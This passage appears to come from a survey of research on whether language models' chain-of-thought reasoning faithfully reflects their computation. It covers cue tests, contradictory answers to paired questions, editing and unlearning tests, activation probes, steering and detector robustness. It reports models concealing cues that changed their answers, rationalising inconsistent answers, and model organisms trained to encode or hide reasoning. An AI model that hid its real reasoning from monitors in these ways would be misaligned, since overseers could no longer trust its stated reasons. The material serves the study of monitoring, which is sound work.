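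Those results would be less impressive if cheating were rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 involved cheating, a detector with the same error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 380 runs without cheating. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the cues consistently, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR worried that this prompt might also make the models mention the cues more often, and tried other prompts designed to make them hide their reasoning. It reports that the results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

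### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits the cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Any readable account has to leave out some of the network's computation. If the model omits the cue only because it is compressing its reasoning, they expect it to sometimes mention the cue when it answers the same question again.

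They therefore asked small models each question 128 times. For a given question, let *n* be the number of attempts in which the model switched to the cued answer, and *c* the number of those whose reasoning mentioned the cue. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts drawn from the *n* mentions the cue, averaged over all questions:

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

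Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If the model switched 20 times and mentioned the cue twice, faithful@1 is 10%. For eight attempts, the chance that none of them mentions the cue is 12/20 × 11/19, or about 35%, so faithful@8 is 65%. Faithful@16 is 97%.

Gemma-3-4b came close to 90% at 16 attempts when the cue was a professor's opinion, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference for any of the three models when the cue was an answer in metadata or a pattern of black squares. Zaman and Srivastava think that models may treat a person's recommendation as something worth acknowledging.

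The measure rises with *k* whenever the model mentions the cue at all, so a rise doesn't show why the other chains left it out. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if disclosure were random, it should rise in a similar way for every kind of cue. But a model that mentioned a cue once in 1,000 attempts would score only 1.6% at 16 attempts, which would look flat. The different curves could therefore reflect only different rates of disclosure. Most users also read only one chain, so a mention in another chain doesn't help them.

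Their other evidence is stronger. They separated the cue's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the written reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they added the cue to the question but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the cue from the question but kept reasoning the model had written with it, choosing only examples that did not mention the cue. With the professor cue, this reasoning alone made the cued answer more likely for all three models on all three sets of questions. The indirect effect was larger than the direct one on two of the three sets for Llama-3-8B, while the direct effect was larger on two for Gemma.

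So the cue had changed the answer by changing the reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that a chain might not mention the cue because its statements usually help the model with its task, and stating where an idea came from may not help.

These chains partly meet Barez and colleagues' requirement about dependence but fail their requirement about completeness. That failure may be acceptable to someone studying how the model reasons, but much less so to a patient whose doctor wants to know whether the model was just agreeing with a colleague's guess.

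### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

In cue tests, a researcher plants an influence in the prompt. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting one. They gave models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", asking each question in a separate conversation. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

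One pair compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was further south, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was further south, it often argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but the model applied different standards to the two questions.

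Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
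- The question that the model got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

These conditions exclude most random errors and simple ignorance. When the researchers sampled many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

The rates ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a much larger budget, partly because it made up reasons for answers to questions it had previously declined to answer. A version of Llama not trained to follow instructions had a rate of 3.25%, compared with 2.09% for a related model with that training, so a learned habit of pleasing users can't fully explain the effect.

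Rewording the question may also make the model recall different facts, from which it then reasons honestly. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this explanation but think it is incomplete. Models sometimes used the same facts each time they were asked one version of a question, but changed them for the other version. Probes could also partly predict the bias before the reasoning began. Still, the researchers describe their evidence for rationalisation as preliminary.

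Researchers found a different kind of failure on hard maths problems. Models sometimes reached a correct answer through a step that did not follow, and presented the result as proved. When the researchers asked the same model about that step separately, it classified the step as illogical.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

Counterfactual simulatability, a broader test, measures whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has no heart disease because they are young. A reader would expect a different answer for an otherwise identical patient who is much older. If the model gives the same answer, the explanation was misleading.

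Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from tables of real data, such as medical or employment records, and asked for a yes/no prediction about one person. The second question in each pair changed at most two of the person's features. Five other models then predicted the answer to the second question, first from the original question and answer alone, and then with the explanation as well. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

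gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they provide 6 of the 20 points still available, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The main results concern explanations written for users, but Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion with chains of thought.

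Part of the remaining gap comes from randomness in the models' answers. Even a predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. This consistent drop suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information about its decisions that another model's explanation lacks. But most of the gain remained, perhaps because the other model reached the answer in a similar way, or because any sensible argument for the answer helps a reader predict the model's next answer.

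In about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One question asked whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, on the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. Averaged over all models, the gain was 6.0% on moral dilemmas of this kind and 42.8% on predicting diabetes.

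Hong and Roth (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 2026) used both people and language models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. Behaviour in ordinary use may be harder to predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) had an AI agent search models' responses to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

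Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model the original conversation and asked it to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe the network's internal activity in words did not make these predictions more accurate. In reasoning models, the researchers also found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from a visible chain of thought. Prediction may have been hard partly because the agent had picked out surprising behaviour, whereas the questions used by Mayne and colleagues listed a few features that could plausibly matter. Some researchers now use such predictions to train models to give better explanations.

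### What a pass or a failure can show

When a model repeatedly switches to a cued answer without mentioning the cue, its written reasoning omits something that affected its answers. This is weaker evidence about any single chain, because that switch might have happened by chance. It also doesn't show that the written steps had no effect.

Passing a cue test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the test covers only the influences that someone planted. A model's chain of thought might mention the professor's opinion but omit the model's tendency to choose the first option on the list. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly point out that consistent answers to their paired questions are necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to match the internal computation.

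A researcher can run simulatability tests without knowing the hidden influence in advance, but a model can pass them with a false account of how it works. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one was inaccurate, but anyone who believed it could still predict every sum the model gets right.

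## Tests that change the text or look inside the network

To test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning steps it wrote, researchers edit those steps and see whether the answer changes, or they alter the network's weights, block parts of its attention or read its activations. Cue tests check whether a chain of thought mentions something that changed the answer, but they don't show whether the answer depends on the written steps.

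### Editing the written reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four edits on a model with 175 billion parameters:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the chain and let the model write the rest.
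- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots.

If removing part of the reasoning or adding mistakes to it doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not need the text. If a string of dots helps as much as real reasoning, the benefit comes from extra computation. If rewording the reasoning lowers accuracy, the model may be storing information in its choice of words.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers then changed the 24% to 20% in the model's chain of thought but left the question unchanged. The model used the altered figure, calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

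The table shows five of the eight multiple-choice question sets. The effect of an edit is the share of answers that differ from the original answer, averaged over the places where the researchers made the edit.

| Questions | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
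| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model could also rely on its written reasoning even when it barely improved accuracy. On LogiQA, editing the reasoning often changed the answer, though writing it out raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

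Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and filler dots did not improve it, so neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation seemed to explain the benefit of reasoning in this model. Baherwani and colleagues later found that filler does help some recent models.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. However, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that scores of this kind largely track accuracy. A model that is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, as in the ARC Easy row, can change its answer on at most 8% of questions, however well its text describes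 what it does.

The kind of training matters as well as size. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied analytical and commonsense questions. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning relied heavily on the reasoning text they wrote, while ordinary instruction-tuned models and other reasoning models often used theirs only to justify an answer they already had.

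### When a robust answer looks unfaithful

Later tests often measure confidence instead of waiting for the answer to change. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, for example, corrupt one step at a time and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. A similar score deletes each of the *T* steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer *a*:

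score = (1/*T*) × Σ |P(*a*, given the whole chain) − P(*a*, given the chain without step *i*)|

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after three reasoning steps, and deleting the steps one at a time gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The changes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.13. A higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning.

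*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares this score with the labels in FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains that human annotators marked as faithful or unfaithful. The results are given as AUROC, which here is the chance that a test rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is guessing. On 633 chains from two small open models, the deletion score got 0.349, so it would have done better with its meaning reversed.

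One possible explanation, according to Angdembay and colleagues, is that a model that has really solved a problem can restore a deleted step from the question, so its answer hardly changes and its chain scores as unfaithful. If the model could not have reached the answer on its own, a rationalisation of that answer no longer supports it once a step is missing, so the chain scores as faithful. Among chains with correct answers, those the annotators judged faithful had an average score of 0.230, compared with 0.405 for those they judged post-hoc.

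The annotators' judgements are also questionable because they could probably see whether each answer was right. Of the chains they labelled unfaithful, 69% had wrong answers, and labelling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696. But this cannot explain the reversal, which was strongest among chains with correct answers, where the score's AUROC was 0.333. The score was also reversed on a separate set of chains, which the researchers had labelled unfaithful if the model switched to a cued answer without mentioning the cue. That result is less independent than it looks, because the faithful chains in that set all came from questions the model could solve without help.

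Deletion tests therefore measure how much the answer depends on the text. Strong dependence is part of faithfulness, but it can also occur because the model can't solve the problem any other way.

### Erasing a step from the weights

Suppose a model is asked whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, and writes that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct. Deleting the second step from the text does not remove the fact from the model, which learned it in training and can still recall it when it answers. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore erase the step from the model's weights in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025).

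They first have the model write a chain of thought, then split it into sentences. For each sentence, they train a fresh copy of the model for five rounds to make that sentence less likely. The training changes only one matrix in each layer, in a part of the network that seems to store facts. It also targets only content words and numbers, because earlier attempts had damaged the model's ability to write reasoning at all. They then have each altered copy answer the original question without writing out any reasoning. If training against any one sentence changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful.

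This conclusion requires that the training removed the intended information and little else. Tutek and colleagues measure the removal by how far the probability of the sentence falls:

efficacy = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, the average fall was 43.2%. The altered models still gave the same answers to 98.3% of other questions from that set, and accuracy on MMLU fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

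Erasing a step changed the answer for 39–64% of the ARC-Challenge chains, depending on which of four small models had written them. Inserting a mistake into the text changed it for only 16–32%. This difference was not consistent across questions and models. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, erasing a step changed the answer for 22% of chains, while inserting a mistake changed it for 50%.

Tutek and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. An unchanged answer may mean the written reasoning was unfaithful, but it may also mean the erasure failed or the model had another valid way to reach the answer. A changed answer is stronger evidence, as long as the erasure did not disturb related knowledge. Some disturbance was hard to avoid in the sports questions because many of the facts overlapped.

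The test is also narrow, because it applies only where a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava point out. It shows whether the text describes what the model relies on when it answers without writing out its reasoning, but it cannot show whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer. It also leaves out the hard problems on which a model needs the written steps as working memory.

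In another experiment, people rated how well individual steps supported the answer. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how much erasing each step lowered the model's confidence, so the steps that most affected the model's confidence were mostly not the ones people found convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg described this gap between faithfulness and plausibility.

### Measuring where the answer gets its information

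Each of these tests covers only part of what faithfulness requires. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) set out three properties that a faithful chain should have, and ways to measure them without designing a new cue or edit for every task. They write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information in the prompt that matters to the answer should reach the answer through the chain.

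**Sufficiency** means that the chain determines the answer. Formally, the entropy H(*A* | *C*) is low. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one answer is certain, and with two possible answers it is highest, at about 0.69 nats, when they are equally likely. (A nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

**Completeness** means that the chain contains everything in the prompt that affects the answer. Formally, the mutual information I(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero, so someone who has read the chain would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt.

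**Necessity** means the answer depends causally on the chain, so changing the chain changes the answer. Transcripts alone cannot establish this, because a chain can match the answer without having influenced it.

A chain can have some of these properties without the others. In the triangle problem with the false line in its prompt, the chain points clearly to 30 cm, but the model answers 32 cm. A reader would confidently predict 30 cm, so the chain would score well on an entropy measure even though it is incomplete.

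Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the chain to a separate reference model and calculating the entropy of that model's answers. This shows whether the text is informative to a model other than the one that wrote it.

For completeness, they compare the answer probabilities of the original model in two conditions. In one, it works normally. In the other, they block attention from the answer to the prompt, so that the answer can draw only on the chain. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they call KL-DE, for "direct effect":

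KL-DE = D( p(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ p(*A* | *C*) ) = Σ p(*A* | *P*, *C*) × ln[ p(*A* | *P*, *C*) / p(*A* | *C*) ]

Suppose there are two possible answers. With the prompt visible, the model gives the cued answer a probability of 0.9. From the chain alone, it gives that answer 0.3. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.989 − 0.195 ≈ 0.79 nats.

The divergence is large here because the prompt moved the model towards an answer that the chain did not support. It would have been zero if the probabilities had been the same in both conditions.

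The matching measure of necessity blocks attention to the chain and leaves the prompt visible:

KL-Nec = D( p(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ p(*A* | *P*) )

If the model in the example also gave the cued answer a probability of 0.9 from the prompt alone, KL-Nec would be zero, because removing the chain would make no difference. A higher value is supposed to mean that the model relies more on its chain.

Blocking attention removes information less completely than hiding text. The model processed the chain with access to the prompt, so its activations at the chain's positions can carry information about the prompt that the words do not. Those activations can still affect the answer. A low KL-DE therefore does not guarantee that a person could find everything relevant in the text.

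The gradient measures need no blocking. For each token *t*, Jia and colleagues calculate *g*ₜ, which is how strongly a tiny change in the token's numerical representation would affect the model's loss on the answer. They then add up these sensitivities:

Grad-DE = sum of *g*ₜ over the prompt / sum of *g*ₜ over prompt, chain and answer

Grad-Nec = sum of *g*ₜ over the chain / sum of *g*ₜ over prompt, chain and answer

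If the sums for prompt, chain and answer were 2, 6 and 2, Grad-DE would be 0.2 and Grad-Nec would be 0.6. A faithful chain should have a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec. Because these are sums, a long chain may get a larger share just by having more tokens. The scores also describe only the effect of very small changes, and removing a whole sentence could have a quite different effect.

### How well the measures agree with cue tests

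Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. They added cues to GPQA science questions and kept the cases in which the cue changed the answer. Four language models then judged whether each chain acknowledged the cue's influence. By their judgment, 89.4% of Qwen's chains and 54.3% of DeepSeek's did, so a good measure should rate Qwen as more faithful.

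The entropy and gradient measures did so. KL-Nec also showed a clear difference between the models but ranked them in the wrong order, because removing the chain had less effect on Qwen, the model that acknowledged cues more often. This may be the same problem that affects the deletion score, since a model may be able to recover its answer from the prompt even if its chain was faithful.

KL-DE has a different weakness. Jia and colleagues found that it behaved erratically when a model was almost certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.999 with the prompt visible. If blocking the prompt lowers that probability to 0.01, the divergence is about 4.6 nats, and if it lowers it to 0.0001, the divergence is about 9.2 nats. The second score is twice as high, although in both cases the model has switched almost completely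 to another answer. The gradient measure varied more smoothly, so Jia and colleagues mainly used gradients when they later trained models to rely more on their text.

This is a fairly weak validation. With only two models to rank, a useless measure has an even chance of getting the order right. The standard of comparison, whether the chain acknowledged a cue, is also the narrow kind of evidence these measures were meant to go beyond. Jia and colleagues describe the measures as complementary diagnostics, not definitive tests of what the model computes.

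### Detectors that read activations

Another approach is to train a detector on a model's activations during faithful and unfaithful reasoning, then use it to classify new chains. The detector can only learn the distinction in its labels, so its accuracy means little unless the reader knows where those labels came from.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes that matched or outperformed monitors that read the text. They took their labels from a cue test, labelling the reasoning as motivated if the model had switched to the cued option, and as merely agreeing with the cue if the model would have chosen that option without the cue. They trained the probes only on chains that did not mention the cue, so the probes could not succeed by detecting an admission.

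They also trained probes to identify which option the cue had favoured. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the probes were right more than 86% of the time at the end of the chain. Accuracy started high, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose again as the model approached its answer. But the probes also worked well when the model had not followed the cue. A model can represent a suggestion in its activations without acting on it, so finding it there does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

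Occhipinti and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, looked for a single direction in activation space that corresponds to faithfulness. They found such directions, "to some extent", in the middle and later layers. Pushing the activations along them restored monitorability in up to 46% of cases, with side effects below 5%.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 46% counts only chains that were unfaithful to begin with, so it does not subtract faithful chains that the push made unfaithful. Nguyen and colleagues tried similar interventions on three other models and measured the net change in how often chains mentioned a cue. The effect was reliable only in the largest, Gemma 3 12B. On MMLU, the push raised the share of its chains that mentioned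 the cue from 62% to 89%. The model chose the cued answer about as often as before, but the share of those choices with no mention of the cue fell from 31% to 5%. On GPQA, the net increase in mentions was only 6 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of 0.71–0.98 on MMLU and 0.61–0.70 on GPQA. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they chose the best layer using the same data they reported results on. A language model labelled each chain by whether it mentioned the cue. Anyone can check that by reading the chain, so the probes add little as detectors. Nguyen and colleagues used them only to choose a layer for steering, and found no relationship between how well the probes did on the GPQA cues and how well steering worked.

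Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, followed activations through the whole chain instead of reading them at one point. Their method has four steps:

1. It translates the activations in each layer into words, according to which words they make the model more likely to write later.
2. It divides the chain into five equal parts and averages the activations for each layer and part.
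3. It compares faithful and unfaithful chains for the same questions and picks out words associated with faithful reasoning, such as "provided" and "assess".
4. For a new chain, it measures how strongly the activations match these words, and how the match changes through the layers and over the course of the chain. A simple classifier then predicts whether the chain is faithful.

Wang and colleagues also used the word list to place the visible text in the same space as the activations. The internal and written trajectories moved more similarly in faithful chains, especially near the end. This comparison motivated the method, but the classifier uses only the internal trajectory.

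In BonaFide, every chain ends in a wrong answer that a cue had suggested, and a chain is labeled faithful if it acknowledges relying on the cue. The other four sets belong to FaithCoT-Bench, where expert annotators judged whether each chain was faithful. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faithful chains and accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing would score 0.5. All four methods use small Qwen models.

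| Chains | Language model reading the text | Changes in answer probabilities | Probe on the last token | Internal trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.581 | 0.631 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| AQuA | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA | 0.606 | 0.709 | 0.561 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.559 | 0.768 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.444 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.641 |

The trajectory method averaged 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternatives. It did best where the label depended on acknowledging a cue and worst on HLE-Bio, a set of hard biomedical questions. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and applied it to another, it kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy. Since guessing scores 0.5, the method lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

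A more basic problem with calling these trajectories the model's computation is that the model being recorded often didn't write the chain. Wang and colleagues fed finished chains into Qwen3 or Llama 3.1 and recorded the activations, but many of the chains came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In those cases, the detector measures how one model processes another model's text. This may still reveal unfaithful reasoning, but it doesn't directly show how the original model reached its answer.

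The internal signs of unfaithfulness may also differ between chains with right and wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues trained separate probes on the two kinds of chain, again using the labels from FaithCoT-Bench. A probe could distinguish faithful from unfaithful chains with wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC 0.67) and with right answers in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.70). No probe trained on one kind of chain worked on the other. The samples were small, with as few as 26 unfaithful chains in one group, so the study could have missed a common pattern.

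They also tested two ways of producing unfaithful chains for training. The first was to tell models to justify a given answer. Probes easily recognised the resulting chains but were no use on chains that people had labelled. The second used cues that the chains didn't mention, and probes trained on these chains did carry over in some cases, to chains with wrong answers. A detector can therefore do very well on artificial examples without learning anything that helps with ordinary ones.

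Reading the text remains competitive when the reader is a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini, given only the question and the model's response, got an AUROC of 0.782 on FaithCoT-Bench. Its AUROC was 0.830 when the answer was right and 0.679 when it was wrong. On Llama's wrong answers, its scores were almost uncorrelated with the activation probe's, and combining the two worked modestly better than GPT-4o-mini alone.

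## Why faithfulness is hard to verify

A direct test of faithfulness would compare the written reasoning with the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can inspect both in open models, but they cannot yet interpret the computation as a process of reasoning. Every test therefore measures something that should accompany faithfulness, such as whether the model mentions a cue. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes all existing measures as proxies for this reason and notes that there is no gold standard to check them against.

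### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a model scores an essay 3 out of 5. When the prompt adds that the pupil's teacher gave it a 4, the model praises the essay's structure and evidence and gives it a 4, without mentioning the teacher. The model fails a cue test because the teacher's score changed its answer but doesn't appear in its reasoning.

The same model can pass a test in which a researcher edits its written reasoning. If she replaces the praise for the evidence with criticism, the model goes back to a 3. If she keeps the praise but removes the teacher's score from the prompt, the model still gives a 4. The answer depends on the written reasons, and the teacher's score affected the answer by changing those reasons.

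A different model might write that the teacher gave the essay a 4 and that it agrees, then give a 4 no matter how anyone edits the rest of its reasoning. It would pass the cue test and fail the editing test. Both tests work as intended in these cases, and their results differ because the cue test checks completeness while the editing test checks dependence.

Running more tests helps, but only up to a point. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, express the limit as a theorem. Let R(*M*) be the record of how a model *M* responds to a chosen set of changes to its question or its text. A behavioural test calculates a score *g* from that record. If a faithful model *F* and an unfaithful model *U* respond identically, then

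R(*F*) = R(*U*), so *g*(R(*F*)) = *g*(R(*U*)),

and the test must give both models the same score.

Suppose two models check whether numbers are divisible by 9, and both write that they add up the digits. One does this, while the other divides by 9 internally. Researchers can't tell the models apart by changing only the number in the question, however many numbers they try. Editing the written digit sum might reveal the difference, because only one model uses it. But if the model that divides has learned to change its answer to match an edited sum, researchers would have to examine the networks' internal computations.

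Researchers who examine a model's activations still have to work out what they mean. Li and colleagues trained probes on DeepSeek-14B's activations to predict whether its reasoning about a piece of code contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. But they recorded the activations while the model reread its finished reasoning, and classifiers given only the text did about as well. The probes may therefore have detected only what the model had just read.

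Li and colleagues then removed the part of the activations along one probe's direction. This changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code, while removing random directions changed it on 5 to 11. That is some evidence that the probe's direction affects the verdict, but the difference was only borderline significant.

### Measures that disagree

If different measures all track faithfulness, training a model to do better on one should usually improve its scores on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called FaithMATE. A model writes several chains of thought for each question, and the researchers score them with one measure. They then train the model to write chains like the highest-scoring ones and check whether its scores on the other measures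 improve.

Four of the measures use Lanham and colleagues' edits, which cut the reasoning short, add mistakes to it, reword it or replace it with dots. A fifth compares which words in the question influence the reasoning and which influence the answer. Sun and colleagues call these five measures contextual. Their parametric measure erases individual steps from the model's weights, as Tutek and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

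Training on the parametric measure improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, including all 22 that involved cutting or dots. Training on a contextual measure improved the parametric score in 40 of 48, but the gains varied widely. On one set of questions, training on the dots measure produced about 83% of the gain from training on the parametric measure directly, while training on inserted mistakes produced only about a fifth. Sun and colleagues call the relationship asymmetric and recommend the parametric measure as the more reliable training target.

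The asymmetry is mostly in how consistent the gains were. The success rates are almost the same, at 85% and 83%, and the 85% figure leaves out one combination of model and training method that the 83% figure includes.

The editing measures agreed less well with one another. Training on one of them improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, while random changes would give about 72. Training on inserted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. In one Llama model, the same training roughly doubled the inserted-mistake score, from 0.097 to 0.191, but barely changed the cutting score and moved the rewording score further from its ideal value of 0, from −0.022 to −0.038.

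A likely reason is that the rewording test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the text changes, while the other three reward it for changing its answer. A model that learns to react to mistakes in its reasoning may also start to react to harmless rewording.

Higher scores also may not mean the text is more faithful. Before training, one model correctly chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, but wrote that spas mainly offer beauty treatments or stress relief and might not improve health. After training, it cited a fact from the question, that rest is good for health. The new text supports the answer better, but it doesn't show that the model relied on that fact. Sun and colleagues say they measured agreement between the tests, not whether any of them is valid.

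### Detectors under new conditions

Detectors trained to recognise unfaithful reasoning may also work only on chains like those they were trained on. Mohammad and colleagues tested six detectors on 14,996 chains based on 750 questions. They labelled each chain partly by how they had produced it, for example by adding a decisive cue that the chain's text did not mention, and people checked the labels.

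The first four columns of the table show AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how often a detector's result changed after an edit that should not affect faithfulness, such as rewording or translating the chain.

| What the detector uses | Familiar conditions | New subject | New model | New language | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of cues | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 31% |
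| Responses to edits | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 28% |
| Final-layer activations | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 25% |
| Behaviour and activations | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 27% |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 28% |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 10% |

The detector that did best under familiar conditions lost the most accuracy on average under other conditions. SIFT, the researchers' own detector, tracks activations across layers and reasoning steps, and its training penalises rules that work only under some conditions. It was the most stable, but partly because it gave no verdict on 51% of the chains. Averaging several copies of a simpler detector worked almost as well, with a combined score of 0.71 compared with 0.72 for SIFT.

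Some verdicts also changed when the researchers retrained the same detector from a different random starting point. The researchers attribute over 80% of the instability to this randomness, but their figures support that only for the attention-based detector. For the other five detectors, randomness accounts for about 30%, so most of their changed verdicts came from the new conditions.

The test assumes that the changes don't affect faithfulness. Mohammad and colleagues checked that the labels still applied after each change, but not that the model still reached its answer the same way. If a model handles a translated question differently, a change in the detector's verdict might be correct.

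### Models with known flaws

Another approach is to train a flaw into a model deliberately, so that researchers know what a test should find. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, made three such model organisms from Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model:

- **Post-hoc reasoning:** the prompt gave the correct answer, and the model learned to write out a normal solution anyway.
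- **Encoded reasoning:** the model learned to write correct solutions in a code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words.
- **Internalised reasoning:** the model learned to write reasoning about an unrelated problem, then answer the original question.

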